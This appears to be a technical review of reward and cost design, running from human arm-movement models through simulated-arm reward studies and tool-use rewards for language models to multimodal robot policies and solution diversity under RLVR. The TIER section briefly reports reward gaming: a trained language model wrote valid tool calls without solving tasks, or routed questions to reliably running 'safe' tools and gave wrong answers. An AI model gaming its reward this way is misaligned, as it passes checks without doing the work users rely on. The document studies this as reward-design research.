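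Flash and Hogan (1985) proposed that people minimise *jerk*, the rate of change of the hand's acceleration. Their cost is the squared jerk added up over the whole movement. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives the resulting position as

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + (*x*₁ − *x*₀)(10*s*³ − 15*s*⁴ + 6*s*⁵),

where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the start and end positions and *s* is the share of the movement time that has passed. Every coordinate follows the same curve, so the path is always straight. The speed peaks halfway through, at 1.875 times its average. The formula contains nothing about the arm, so it predicts the same path for a heavy arm and a light one.

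Uno, Kawato and Suzuki (1989), in *Formation and Control of Optimal Trajectory in Human Multijoint Arm Movement*, thought it strange that the best movement should not depend on the arm's length or on outside forces. They proposed a cost based on *torque*, the turning force at a joint:

½ ∫ [(rate of change of shoulder torque)² + (rate of change of elbow torque)²] d*t*.

Torque depends on the arm's mass and posture and on anything pulling on the hand. The two costs predict similar paths for ordinary movements in front of the body, so Uno and colleagues looked for situations where their predictions differ. They recorded people moving a handle in a horizontal plane while unable to see their arm.

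| Movement | Minimum jerk predicts | Minimum torque change predicts | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two points in front of the body | straight path | roughly straight path | roughly straight path |
| From an arm stretched out sideways to a point in front | straight path | gently curved path | gently curved path, almost always |
| Through one of two mirror-image points, one further from the body | mirror-image paths with the same speed profile | one speed peak through the far point, two through the near one | one peak through the far point, two through the near one |
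| Against the pull of a spring | straight path | curved path | curved path, once used to the spring |

People's movements matched the torque-change predictions in all four situations. This is good evidence against minimum jerk, at least for these movements, but it doesn't show that torque change is the right cost function in general. *The Inactivation Principle* (2008) reports that minimum torque change failed to predict the curvature of movements when the calculation included the torques that hold the arm against gravity.

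Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, made the costs easier to tell apart by removing the fixed endpoint. Twenty people closed their eyes and, starting from five different arm postures, touched a 2.5 m tall vertical bar. They could touch it at any height, but most people kept returning to a preferred part of the bar, which depended on the starting posture.

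The researchers then looked for a cost that would explain these 2,000 movements. They took eight costs from earlier work, including hand jerk, torque change, muscle effort and the mechanical energy spent turning the joints, and combined them in a weighted sum. For each set of weights, a computer calculated the optimal path and measured how far it was from the person's average path. An outer search adjusted the weights to reduce that distance, which required solving about 10,000 planning problems. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference.

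On average, energy made up about 40% of the best-fitting cost and the smoothness of the joint movements about 35%. Torque change and muscle effort contributed almost nothing. To compare the costs directly, Berret and colleagues fixed one mixture of energy and joint acceleration for everyone. From two of the starting postures, people's fingers generally passed slightly above the straight line to the bar. Joint acceleration alone predicted a path that bent well below the line, and energy alone predicted one too far above it. The mixture got the curvature about right, but it missed the point people touched by about 8 cm on average, compared with 5 cm for joint smoothness alone. Muscle effort alone missed by up to 23 cm.

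Different costs described people's movements best in the two experiments, possibly because only the reaches to the bar involved gravity. Berret and colleagues also searched only combinations of their eight costs, so a cost outside that list might fit as well or better. There is stronger evidence that the choice of cost matters, because costs that all sound reasonable, such as saving energy or moving smoothly, lead to visibly different successful movements.

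The optimal cost hardly changed over parts of the bar, and Berret and colleagues suggest that people may aim to keep the cost below a threshold instead of finding the exact minimum. This would explain some of the variation between attempts. In the obstacle room, the three routes have final returns of 8.5, 8.8 and 9.0, so a learner that accepts any return within 10% of the best could end up on any of them.

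### Simulated people with rewards that researchers can change

Researchers can only infer what a person's movements optimise, but in simulation they can set the reward and see how the movement changes. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), Selder, Kristensson and colleagues did this with more than 500 policies. Most of them controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In the main task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. In a pointing task, it had to keep its fingertip inside a virtual sphere for half a second.

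The reward at each moment was

bonus weight × bonus − distance weight × distance − effort weight × effort.

The bonus was 1 when the simulated person reached a goal state, such as a correctly pressed button, and 0 otherwise. The distance term depended on how far the fingertip was from the target. The table gives results without an effort term. It also includes parking a toy car with a joystick and typing on a keyboard, two tasks the researchers used to check their conclusions.

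| Reward | Buttons, success | Pointing, success | Toy car, success | Typing, wrong characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | under 25% | under 25% | 0% | over 75% |
| Distance only | under 25% | under 25% | 40% | over 75% |
| Distance and bonus | nearly 100% | at least 90% | 100% | at most 10% |

The two single-term rewards failed for different reasons. The bonus alone describes the button task correctly, since only a proper press earns it. But the learner seldom pressed the right button by chance, and it learned to press only the green one reliably. With distance alone, it recognised the right button and moved towards it, but touched it from the side. A finger resting against the button is about as close as one pressing it, so pressing earns almost no extra reward. In the typing task, the distance-only policy sometimes tried to press the keys from below. More training might help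 a learner that has only the bonus, but it wouldn't correct a reward that is about as high for touching as for pressing.

In a fifth task, tracking a moving sphere, the bonus alone worked well. The learner could collect it at every moment it stayed inside the sphere, so it got frequent feedback without a distance term. But large bonus weights made tracking less accurate. In the button task, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave perfect success without an effort term, although training took 12 million steps with a weight of 8 and 24 million with a weight of 100.

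Selder and colleagues compared four effort terms. The first penalised only muscle commands. The second added a penalty on changes in torque, much like the cost that Uno and colleagues proposed. The third added a penalty on joint acceleration, and the fourth added penalties on jerk and mechanical work. When the effort weight was too high, the arm failed differently with each term. With the first, it bent and rose but stopped below the button. With the second, it didn't move at all, and with the third, it lifted without bending. With the fourth, it reached only the lower buttons. Penalties can also be too high in the obstacle room, where multiplying the room's three penalties by more than 10 would make standing still the best policy.

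Once the weights were suitable, the effort term mattered much less. An earlier button-pressing study, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), found that adding a bonus removed most of the visible differences between effort terms. One remaining difference was that the hand rotated to press the green button when the reward penalised muscle commands alone. In these studies, the effort term therefore strongly affected whether the simulated person succeeded, but had only limited effects on how it succeeded.

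The formula for distance had a clearer effect on successful movements. When the reward combined a bonus with the plain distance to the red button, the simulated person pressed the button with its fingertip. With the squared distance, or an exponential version that levels off far from the target, it used the part of the index finger nearest the hand and often needed several attempts. A higher effort weight removed similar presses with the back of the hand. In the tracking task, policies trained with all three terms tended to stay on the left of the sphere under plain distance and on the right under squared distance, although the reward did not specify a side.

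Selder and colleagues recognise that only experiments can show whether their distance terms bias the result. Training one policy takes between 12 and 72 hours, so they trained many of the settings only once or three times, and some small differences between formulas may be due to chance. The earlier study found the highest success rates with exponential distance in most conditions, whereas the later one found them with plain distance. In both studies, the button task needed a distance term and a bonus. For new tasks, the later study recommends starting with those two and adding an effort term only if the movement is unstable.

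### Rewarding the result or the resemblance

Designers who have a good demonstration could also reward the robot for following it. Suppose the demonstration takes the left-hand route in six steps, and the reward is the share of those steps that the robot reproduces. A robot that arrives by the right-hand route and matches only the first and last steps scores 0.33. One that follows the left-hand route for five steps and then breaks down before arriving scores 0.83.

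*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu et al., 2026) studies this problem in language models that use software tools. To find the weather at the destination of someone's next flight, for example, a model has to look up the flight, extract the destination and then request the forecast. Many tasks allow several valid sequences of calls, because some steps can happen in either order or two tools do the same job. *TIER* defines a reward as *trajectory-invariant* if it depends only on properties that a program can check from the calls and the tools, not on similarity to a reference sequence.

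Their reward has a maximum of 10 points, which they rescale to 1:

- **Format, 1 point:** the program can read the whole sequence of calls.
- **Correct use of the tools, 3 points:** one point each for valid tool names, parameters and data types. Each mistake in the parameters or types costs a quarter of a point, and an invalid tool name forfeits all three points.
- **Execution, 1 point:** every call runs without an error.
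- **Answer, 5 points:** the final answer is correct.

A sequence that runs perfectly but gives the wrong answer scores 0.5. Every sequence that passes all the checks scores 1, however long it is. With lower weights on the answer, the model learned to write valid calls without solving the task.

The partial credit matters because training compares attempts at the same question. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. This often happens with an outcome reward on hard questions, because every attempt fails. TIER's reward can still give different scores to an attempt with one wrong parameter and an attempt that names a tool that doesn't exist.

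Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on questions that needed up to six calls to tools it had not seen in training. The outcome reward checked only the format and the answer. The reference-matching reward came from an earlier method, ToolRL. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Calls needed | Outcome reward | Reference matching | TIER without the execution check | Full TIER |
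|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 97.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 24.4 | 22.2 | 93.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |

The full reward clearly performed best. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the collapse of reference matching to its penalties for valid alternatives, and note that its reward fluctuated widely during training. But TIER without the execution check is also trajectory-invariant, and it did about as badly as reference matching. So did a version that kept the execution check but dropped the checks on tool use. That model learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, and gave wrong answers. Trajectory invariance is therefore not enough for longer tasks. The results also don't separate the effect of punishing valid alternatives from the effects of other weaknesses in ToolRL's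 feedback.

TIER's advantage carried over to other tests. On BFCL v3, a benchmark with different tools, the model scored 68.9% after training with TIER and 37.3% after reference matching. Behaviour cloning (supervised training on reference solutions) gave 61.5%, lower than the 64.3% the model scored before any of this training. On NestFUL, the model scored 68.4% with TIER and 47.6% with reference matching, even though NestFUL counts only exact matches with a reference solution.

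The main experiments used simulated tools that always respond in the same way and can safely be called repeatedly. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that real tools can be slow, charge money or have irreversible effects. TIER's reward does not depend on any of these factors, so a correct answer earns the same score after three calls as after ten. A small penalty per call would favour the shorter sequence, just as the penalty per step favours the left route in the obstacle room.

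## Whether real demonstrations contain distinct strategies

In the obstacle room, people who see the same scene sometimes go left and sometimes go right. The case for policies that reproduce several routes depends on real demonstrations containing similar differences in strategy. If they rarely do, the ability to represent several modes can't explain why diffusion and flow policies work so well.

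That explanation combines three claims: the demonstrations contain several modes for the same observation, the trained policy keeps them, and keeping them raises the success rate. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the standard policy that Zhang and colleagues trained hardly ever used one of two equally common ways to turn a T-shaped block, yet the block still covered 95% of its target.

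### Regression and flow in the same network

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with regression policies on 28 common benchmarks. The policies took numerical states, camera images or 3D point clouds as input, and some also took language instructions. Pan and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured flow and diffusion by giving them more powerful networks, so they used identical networks for both methods. To turn a flow policy into a regression policy, they fixed the starting noise and the noise level at zero and trained the network to predict the action in one pass.

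Regression fell more than 5% short of flow on only a handful of tasks, all of which demand high precision. With the best of three networks for each method, flow scored 0.98 and regression 0.95 on Push-T, the block-turning task that researchers have often treated as a showcase for multimodal policies. The gap was larger on Tool-Hang, which requires extremely precise positioning, with flow at 0.86 and regression at 0.68. The choice of network made an even larger difference on that task, as regression's best score ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 across the three.

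### Looking for modes in a trained policy

Pan and colleagues then examined the flow policies at states where several actions seemed equally good, such as when the robot in Push-T could pass the T-shaped block on either side. They sampled many actions from different starting noise, and in each case the samples formed a single cluster. In Push-T, all the samples went to the same side.

In a second test, the robot drew 64 actions and carried out their average. If a policy chose left in 60% of draws and right in 40%, this average would take the robot into the obstacle. The benchmark scores hardly fell:

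| How the policy picks its action | Tool-Hang | Kitchen | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting noise | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average of 64 actions | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Zero starting noise | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These policies were clearly not choosing between widely separated actions. That is only weak evidence about the demonstrations, because a policy that reproduced only one of two demonstrated routes would pass the same test. Zhang and colleagues' standard policies would probably have passed it too, even though their data was evenly split.

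For a third test, Pan and colleagues trained a flow policy on the human Tool-Hang demonstrations, ran it with zero starting noise, and kept its successful runs as a new dataset. The policy always produced the same action for the same observation, so the dataset had only one mode for each observation. They then trained new policies on this dataset and averaged the results over three networks.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression |
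|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Flow still did better, so it must have some advantage unrelated to modes. Pan and colleagues say the gap narrowed slightly, but it fell from 20 points to 8. Hidden variety in the human data could account for that 12-point drop, or a network's actions may be easier for another network to learn than a person's.

Another of their experiments, which used smaller networks, helps to separate these explanations. They collected more Tool-Hang data from a policy and added delays and noise to some of it. Averaged over the three networks, flow led regression by 15 points on the deterministic data, 8 points when the policy sometimes paused, and 11 points when its actions were also noisy. On human data, the lead was 29 points. Adding pauses and noise therefore did not widen the gap, but people may vary in ways that this experiment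 did not imitate.

### Varied behaviour without random choices

In the Kitchen benchmark, a simulated robot arm has to complete four subtasks, such as opening a cabinet and turning a knob. People completed them in many different orders across the 566 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues ran each trained policy 1,000 times and counted the orders it used. The order varied about as much with regression as with flow, and setting flow's starting noise to zero instead of drawing it at random made little difference to that variety.

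Datres and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its runs more evenly over more orders. With numerical states as observations, regression reached 3.43 bits and flow 3.08. With camera images, flow reached 2.60 bits and regression 1.81, and flow also completed more subtasks. Whether regression matches flow in Kitchen therefore depends on the type of observation.

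A deterministic policy can behave differently from run to run because the starting situation is never exactly the same. Pan and colleagues think that regression and flow policies both learn to switch abruptly between orders in response to small differences in what they observe. To measure this sensitivity, they slightly disturbed the robot's last action and divided the change in its next action by the size of the disturbance. In Kitchen, the ratio was about 14 for regression and 12 for flow, while on Push-T it was less than 1 for both.

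Such switching can fit the data when there are few demonstrations and many possible observations. Suppose the obstacle room has 20 possible details, such as a rug or an open door, each present with probability one half. That makes about a million possible rooms. Among 1,000 demonstrations, the expected number of pairs that show the same room but different routes is 0.23. With ten details, it would be 234.

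In the sparse case, a network can match nearly every demonstration by learning which side was taken in each room. The demonstrators were indifferent between the routes, but the data contain almost no conflicting examples for the network to average. A smooth network could still steer into the obstacle in a new room that resembled both "left" and "right" rooms, so regression also needs to switch sharply between the two sides. Chew Chia and colleagues consider this sparsity a defect in the data because it hides alternatives that the policy could have learned.

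### A two-step policy that matches flow

To find out what gives flow its advantage, Pan and colleagues built a policy that uses the network twice:

1. In the first pass, the network predicts the action from the observation alone.
2. In the second pass, it receives the observation and a rough version of the action, and predicts the action again. During training, the rough version is 0.9 × the demonstrated action + 0.1 × noise. When the robot runs, it is 0.9 × the first prediction, with no noise.

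Both passes train on squared error against the demonstrated action. The policy never samples, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. On Tool-Hang, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. A version with noise but only one pass succeeded in 54%, as did a version with two passes but no noise. When the first pass received no training signal of its own, the success rate fell to 42%.

The two-step policy also matched flow on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks with language instructions. Pan and colleagues further trained π0, a large robot model already trained on other data, with each method. Average success over four groups of tasks was 90.6% for regression, 92.5% for flow and 92.7% for the two-step policy.

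This is strong evidence that a policy can do well on these benchmarks without reproducing the demonstrators' proportions, but weaker evidence that mode averaging never hurts regression, because a second pass can undo an average. In the obstacle room, the first pass predicts a midpoint of −0.2 m, so the second receives −0.18 m. During training, left routes give the second pass inputs scattered around −0.9 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and right routes give inputs around +0.9 m. An input of −0.18 m is far from both but much more likely to have come from the left, so the best prediction is −1 m and the robot passes safely. A real network might not make this prediction, since it would almost never see such an input in training.

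Pan and colleagues offer a related explanation for flow's advantage, which they call *manifold adherence*. When a small error takes the robot into an unfamiliar state, flow and the two-step policy tend to produce actions closer to combinations of expert actions from similar states. On Push-T, a flow policy that took more steps to generate its actions sampled paths around the block instead of into it. Pan and colleagues do not know why repeated computation has this effect.

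### What a policy needs to keep its modes

Datres and colleagues studied when a policy can represent several modes. Their results use two quantities from their definition of modes: the number of modes *K* for an observation, and the gap Δ, the smallest distance between any two modes. If every midpoint outside the obstacle is valid, the obstacle room has one mode below −0.5 m and another above +0.5 m, so *K* = 2 and Δ = 1 m.

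Their first result applies to latent-variable policies. To recover the right mode, the decoder needs a latent input *z* that carries enough information about the demonstrated action. If it misses the demonstrated mode with probability ρ, and ρ is no worse than uniform guessing, then

information in *z* about the action ≥ *H* − *h*(ρ) − ρ log(*K* − 1).

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the mode given the observation, and *h*(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). For the 60:40 split, *H* is 0.673 nats. With an error rate of 10%, *h*(ρ) is 0.325 nats and the last term is zero, so *z* must carry at least 0.348 nats of information.

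Training can prevent *z* from meeting this requirement. The KL penalty is at least as large as the information in *z*, and the loss multiplies this penalty by a factor β. A policy that ignores *z* has no KL penalty, so its total loss is its reconstruction error *C*. The best policy's total loss is at most *C*, so its *z* carries at most *C*/β. Under absolute error, the best policy that ignores *z* in the obstacle room always goes left, with an average error of 0.8 m. An error rate of 10% is therefore impossible if β is above 0.8/0.348, or about 2.3.

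A β below the limit doesn't guarantee success. On a simulated task with two routes, the limit was 1.25, but success fell from 90% at β = 0.1 to 17% at β = 0.31. With four routes, the limit was 0.365, and success fell from 94% at β = 0.01 to zero at β = 0.04. The widely used policy ACT has a default β of 10, which Datres and colleagues think is likely to produce policies with a single mode. If so, some policies that researchers chose because they can represent several modes may have learned only one.

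Their second result applies to diffusion and flow policies. Let *L* be the most that the action can change per unit change in the starting noise, and let *N* be the number of modes that each receive more than a probability τ. Then

*N* ≤ 1 + [2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)] × *L*/Δ,

rounded down, where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point on the standard bell curve with probability τ below it. A smooth map, with a small *L*, therefore can't reach many widely separated modes. The bound is loose, however. For τ = 0.01 it allows about 545*L*/Δ modes in addition to the first.

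A related result is more useful in practice. If the noise that leads left and the noise that leads right are some distance apart, the noise between them has to lead somewhere, and it produces invalid actions. With *B* as the probability of an invalid action and φ as the height of the bell curve,

*L* × *B* ≥ (*N* − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)).

For the robot to take each side in more than 25% of runs and crash in at most 1%, *L* must be at least 15.9 m per unit of noise. Training methods that keep a network smooth, often for stability, can therefore eliminate modes or cause more crashes.

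Datres and colleagues checked this on their four simulated navigation tasks, where regression averaged the routes and never succeeded. The table gives their estimates for a flow policy.

| Task | Valid routes | *L*/Δ | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 0% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 0.1% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 53% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 59% |

On the two tasks with 16 routes, each of the seven policy types that could represent several modes found at least 94% of the routes, but none succeeded in more than 52% of runs.

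### Counting modes in benchmark data

Those navigation tasks have several modes by design. To find out whether common benchmarks do too, Datres and colleagues developed a way to estimate the number of modes in a dataset. For a given state, their method finds the closest state in each of the other demonstrations and keeps those within a fixed distance. It fits a mixture of bell curves to these states and the actions that followed. Because nearby states may require different actions, it then uses the mixture to calculate the distribution of actions at the given state. It counts the peaks in this distribution that hold at least 2.5% of the probability.

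On the four navigation tasks, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92, almost exactly right. The robot datasets gave much lower numbers:

| Dataset | Average modes, next 10 actions | Average modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

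The first five datasets are standard simulation benchmarks, and most of their states seem to have a single mode. This is more direct evidence about the data than Pan and colleagues' tests of trained policies. But the average number of modes per state is a poor measure of how much modes matter. In the obstacle room, a run averages 6.8 steps and only the first step offers a choice, so the average is about 1.15 modes. That is close to the figures for Kitchen and block pushing, yet regression crashes every time in the obstacle room. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated in initial or branching states.

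The method also depends on having close neighbours to compare. When Datres and colleagues reduced the allowed distance from 0.5 to 0.3, the Kitchen estimates fell to exactly 1.00. The stricter setting may have removed states that only looked alike, or it may have left too few demonstrations to reveal a second mode. Sparse data can also prevent a policy from learning multiple modes.

Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, take a middle position. They argue that a robot needs several modes at junctions, while most of a task follows a nearly fixed path. Their policy learns a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and begins generating each action from

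(1 − *w*) × recent actions + *w* × noise.

Training sets *w* by finding moments in the data with similar past actions and measuring how far apart the next actions are. In the obstacle room, the average difference between two demonstrators' midpoints is 0.96 m at the fork and close to zero once they have chosen a side, so the policy would use much more noise at the fork. This method measures only spread, so one broad cluster of actions could give the same value as two narrow ones.

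Jia and colleagues tested their method on four real tasks, several of which offered a choice, such as lifting a cup by its handle or its rim. They report a 16.67% higher average success rate than ordinary flow, with 83% less delay in computing actions. These results support adding randomness selectively, but they do not show how often such choices occur in data that researchers collected for other purposes.

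### When losing a mode does no harm

Tissue grasping, the last dataset in the table, is the clearest real case of two modes. A surgical robot has to grasp a piece of bowel tissue on either side of a sensitive area. Datres and colleagues recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and ran each trained policy 20 times.

| Policy | Sides used | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | neither | 0 |
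| Flow | both | 19 |
| Latent variable, KL penalty | both | 17 |
| Latent variable, Sinkhorn penalty | one | 17 |
| Latent variable, MMD penalty | both | 13 |

The Sinkhorn and MMD penalties act on the overall distribution of *z*, not on each demonstration separately, so the limit on β does not apply to them. Regression went into the sensitive area in all 20 runs. The policy that lost one side did as well as one policy that kept both and better than another. With so few runs, only regression was clearly worse than the others, but the results suggest that avoiding the average mattered more than keeping both sides.

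This result is compatible with Pan and colleagues' findings. Each observation given to the surgical policy had only four numbers: the three coordinates of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper was open. The 90 demonstrations therefore contained many conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. Such conflicts are much rarer with Kitchen states, which have 30 numbers, or camera images, which have thousands.

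The simulation benchmarks also show that a multimodal policy can outperform regression for reasons unrelated to multimodality. Meta-World's 50 tasks have close to one mode per state, yet the best latent-variable policy succeeded in 74% of runs and regression in 58%. Flow, which can also represent several modes, succeeded in only 34%. On block pushing, regression averaged 1.99 of 2 goals, more than any other policy. How well each method trained on a given task seems to have mattered more than its ability to represent several modes.

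The two papers make a good case that covering modes is not the main reason flow policies succeed on standard benchmarks, but they don't show that regression is safe wherever a benchmark score looks good. Both also tested policies in the conditions they were trained for, so neither measured the benefit Zhang and colleagues mention of having an alternative strategy when the environment changes.

### Why large datasets may differ

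Pan and colleagues leave open how common modes are in data from many tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave the same question open for large real-robot datasets. There are good reasons to expect more modes in such data. Many operators with different habits contribute, and a vague instruction such as "pick up a vegetable" may lead one operator to the carrot and another to the radish. More data also makes similar observations with different actions more likely. This is how a policy in Chew Chia and colleagues' artificial task found every mode once the dataset was large enough.

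Other features of large datasets reduce the number of apparent modes. Extra cameras, longer histories and precise instructions help the policy tell situations apart. If operators go left when the floor is dry and right when it is wet, adding a camera that shows the water leaves one correct action for each situation instead of two apparent modes.

The LIBERO results do not settle the question. They cover many tasks, but the estimated number of modes is only 1.01 to 1.03. Pan and colleagues also started from a model already trained as a flow policy on large amounts of robot data, so their comparison tests regression for adapting such a model, not for training one from scratch.

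### A measurement that would settle it

The most direct test would be to return a robot to the same state many times and record what people do. If 20% of people choose the less common route, there is an 11% chance that it never appears in ten repeats and a 1% chance that it never appears in 20. Repeats by one person would show whether that person is indifferent between the routes, and repeats by different people would show differences in style. The results should include the share of runs that pass through at least one fork, because averaging over states makes a single decisive fork look unimportant.

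Researchers could then train a regression policy and a flow policy, both using the same network, on each of two datasets of equal size, one containing all the modes and the other containing only one. If the regression policy succeeds when trained on the single mode but fails when trained on all of them, averaging is the problem. If the flow policy does equally well with either dataset, the extra modes bring no benefit in the original environment. Researchers could then block the most common route and run all the policies again, which would test whether the extra modes help when conditions change.

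Existing recordings contain too few repeated states to provide this evidence. Simulated benchmarks could provide it with little effort, but for real robots, someone would have to rebuild a sample of the recorded scenes and ask operators to start again from the same point.

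## What picks the solution when every correct one earns the same

Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal without touching the obstacle and 0 for anything else. With this outcome reward, the designers don't have to assign values to steps, vases and turns. The left route, the right route, the loop and every mixture of the three also earn the same return. Training will still produce one particular mixture, which depends on the policy that training starts from, any penalty for moving away from that policy, and how the algorithm updates it.

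The same question applies to language models. Developers often train them by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A problem may have several correct solutions, and they all earn 1.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

To stop a policy drifting too far during training, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the base policy takes trajectory *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability under the trained policy. Training then maximises

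Σ *q*(*x*) *R*(*x*) − β Σ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*) / *b*(*x*)],

where *R* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since *R*(*x*) equals β log exp(*R*(*x*)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

−β Σ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*) / (*b*(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/β))].

Let *Z* be the total of *b*(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/β) over all trajectories. Dividing by *Z* gives a probability distribution,

*p**(*x*) = *b*(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

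and the objective becomes

β log *Z* − β KL(*q* ‖ *p**).

The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the KL divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p**. The best policy is therefore the base policy with each probability multiplied by exp(*R*/β) and rescaled.

Trajectories with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between those probabilities doesn't change. Suppose a robot trained on the demonstrations goes left in 48% of runs, right in 32% and into the obstacle in 20%. Its successful runs split 60:40 between left and right, as the demonstrations do. The table shows the best policy for different penalties.

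| Policy | Left | Right | Into the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| β = 1 | 54.9% | 36.6% | 8.4% |
| β = 0.5 | 58.0% | 38.7% | 3.3% |
| β = 0.2 | 59.9% | 39.9% | 0.2% |

The robot crashes less as β falls, but its successes always split 60:40. The loop never appears, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the base policy with failures removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Among policies that always succeed, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy. In the obstacle room, the divergence is 0.22 for the filtered model's 60:40 split, 0.73 for always going left and 1.14 for always going right. When β is exactly zero, all three policies are equally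 good.

The same β can also lead to very different success rates, depending on how often the base policy succeeds. For the best policy to succeed 90% of the time, β has to be 0.23 if the base policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and 0.45 if it succeeds in half of them.

### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to stay near the base policy even without a KL penalty. They wanted to know why models forget less of their earlier abilities when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than when they learn it from examples.

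In their most controlled test, ParityMNIST, a network sees a handwritten digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for any even image. The researchers first trained a small network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, with 500 images for each task. They labelled each digit image with one of its five correct answers, chosen at random. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

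Someone has to choose the labels for supervised training. One version labelled every image of an even digit 0 and every image of an odd digit 1. Another randomly assigned 0 or 4 to even digits and 1 or 5 to odd ones. The network learned whichever labels it was given, although other digits of the same parity were equally correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity, so the network could keep most of its existing tendencies.

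Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. Removing the odd digits and rescaling gives each even digit 20%, and the resulting policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the base policy. Always answering 0 is just as correct but has a divergence of 1.71.

The networks trained by reinforcement learning forgot less about clothing at the same accuracy on the digits. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the forward KL from the base policy on the digit task, the runs from both methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation (*R*² = 0.96). For measures of how far the network's weights had moved, *R*² was at most 0.58.

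The researchers could also calculate the correct labels closest to the base network's answers. Supervised training on those labels preserved more than reinforcement learning did. Staying close to the base policy therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm, and reinforcement learning evidently did not reach the closest correct policy.

In the larger experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in simulation. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left performance on earlier tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised training improved performance on the new task but reduced it on the old ones. The quadratic fit for the language models had an *R*² of 0.71, and the researchers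 attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates.

The supervised examples for mathematics, science and the robot came from other models, which likely explains why they moved the policy away from its existing behavior. A further test on the science questions supports this explanation, since the results depended on whether the answers came from the policy being trained. An algorithm that sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the correct ones behaved much like full reinforcement learning, while a method that used another model's answers, including wrong ones to avoid, behaved like supervised training.

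Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, reinforcement learning reaches the fully correct policy closest to the base policy. In that setting, the learner repeatedly discards its failures and refits the policy to its successes. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's conditions.

### Counting solutions separately from successes

If reinforcement learning always ended at the closest correct policy, a model that could solve a problem in several ways would still solve it in several ways after training. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* with ModeBench, a benchmark of problems that each have several correct solutions. The tasks are colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a Python function that returns factors, solving an equation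 step by step, and choosing ingredients for a snack.

A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. One problem asks for an expression that makes 18 from 3, 6 and 9. The answers 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 count as two solutions, but 6 + 3 + 9 counts as the same solution as 3 + 6 + 9. Tasks differ in what counts as a distinct solution. In the Python problems, two differently written functions count as one solution if they return the same factors for the test inputs.

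Counting the distinct correct answers in a sample would mix variety with accuracy, because a model that succeeds more often has more chances to produce a new solution. ModeBench instead measures the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ *q_c*²,

where *q_c* is the share of correct answers that use solution *c*. The 60:40 split in the obstacle room has a diversity of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, however often the robot crashes. Always going left has a diversity of zero.

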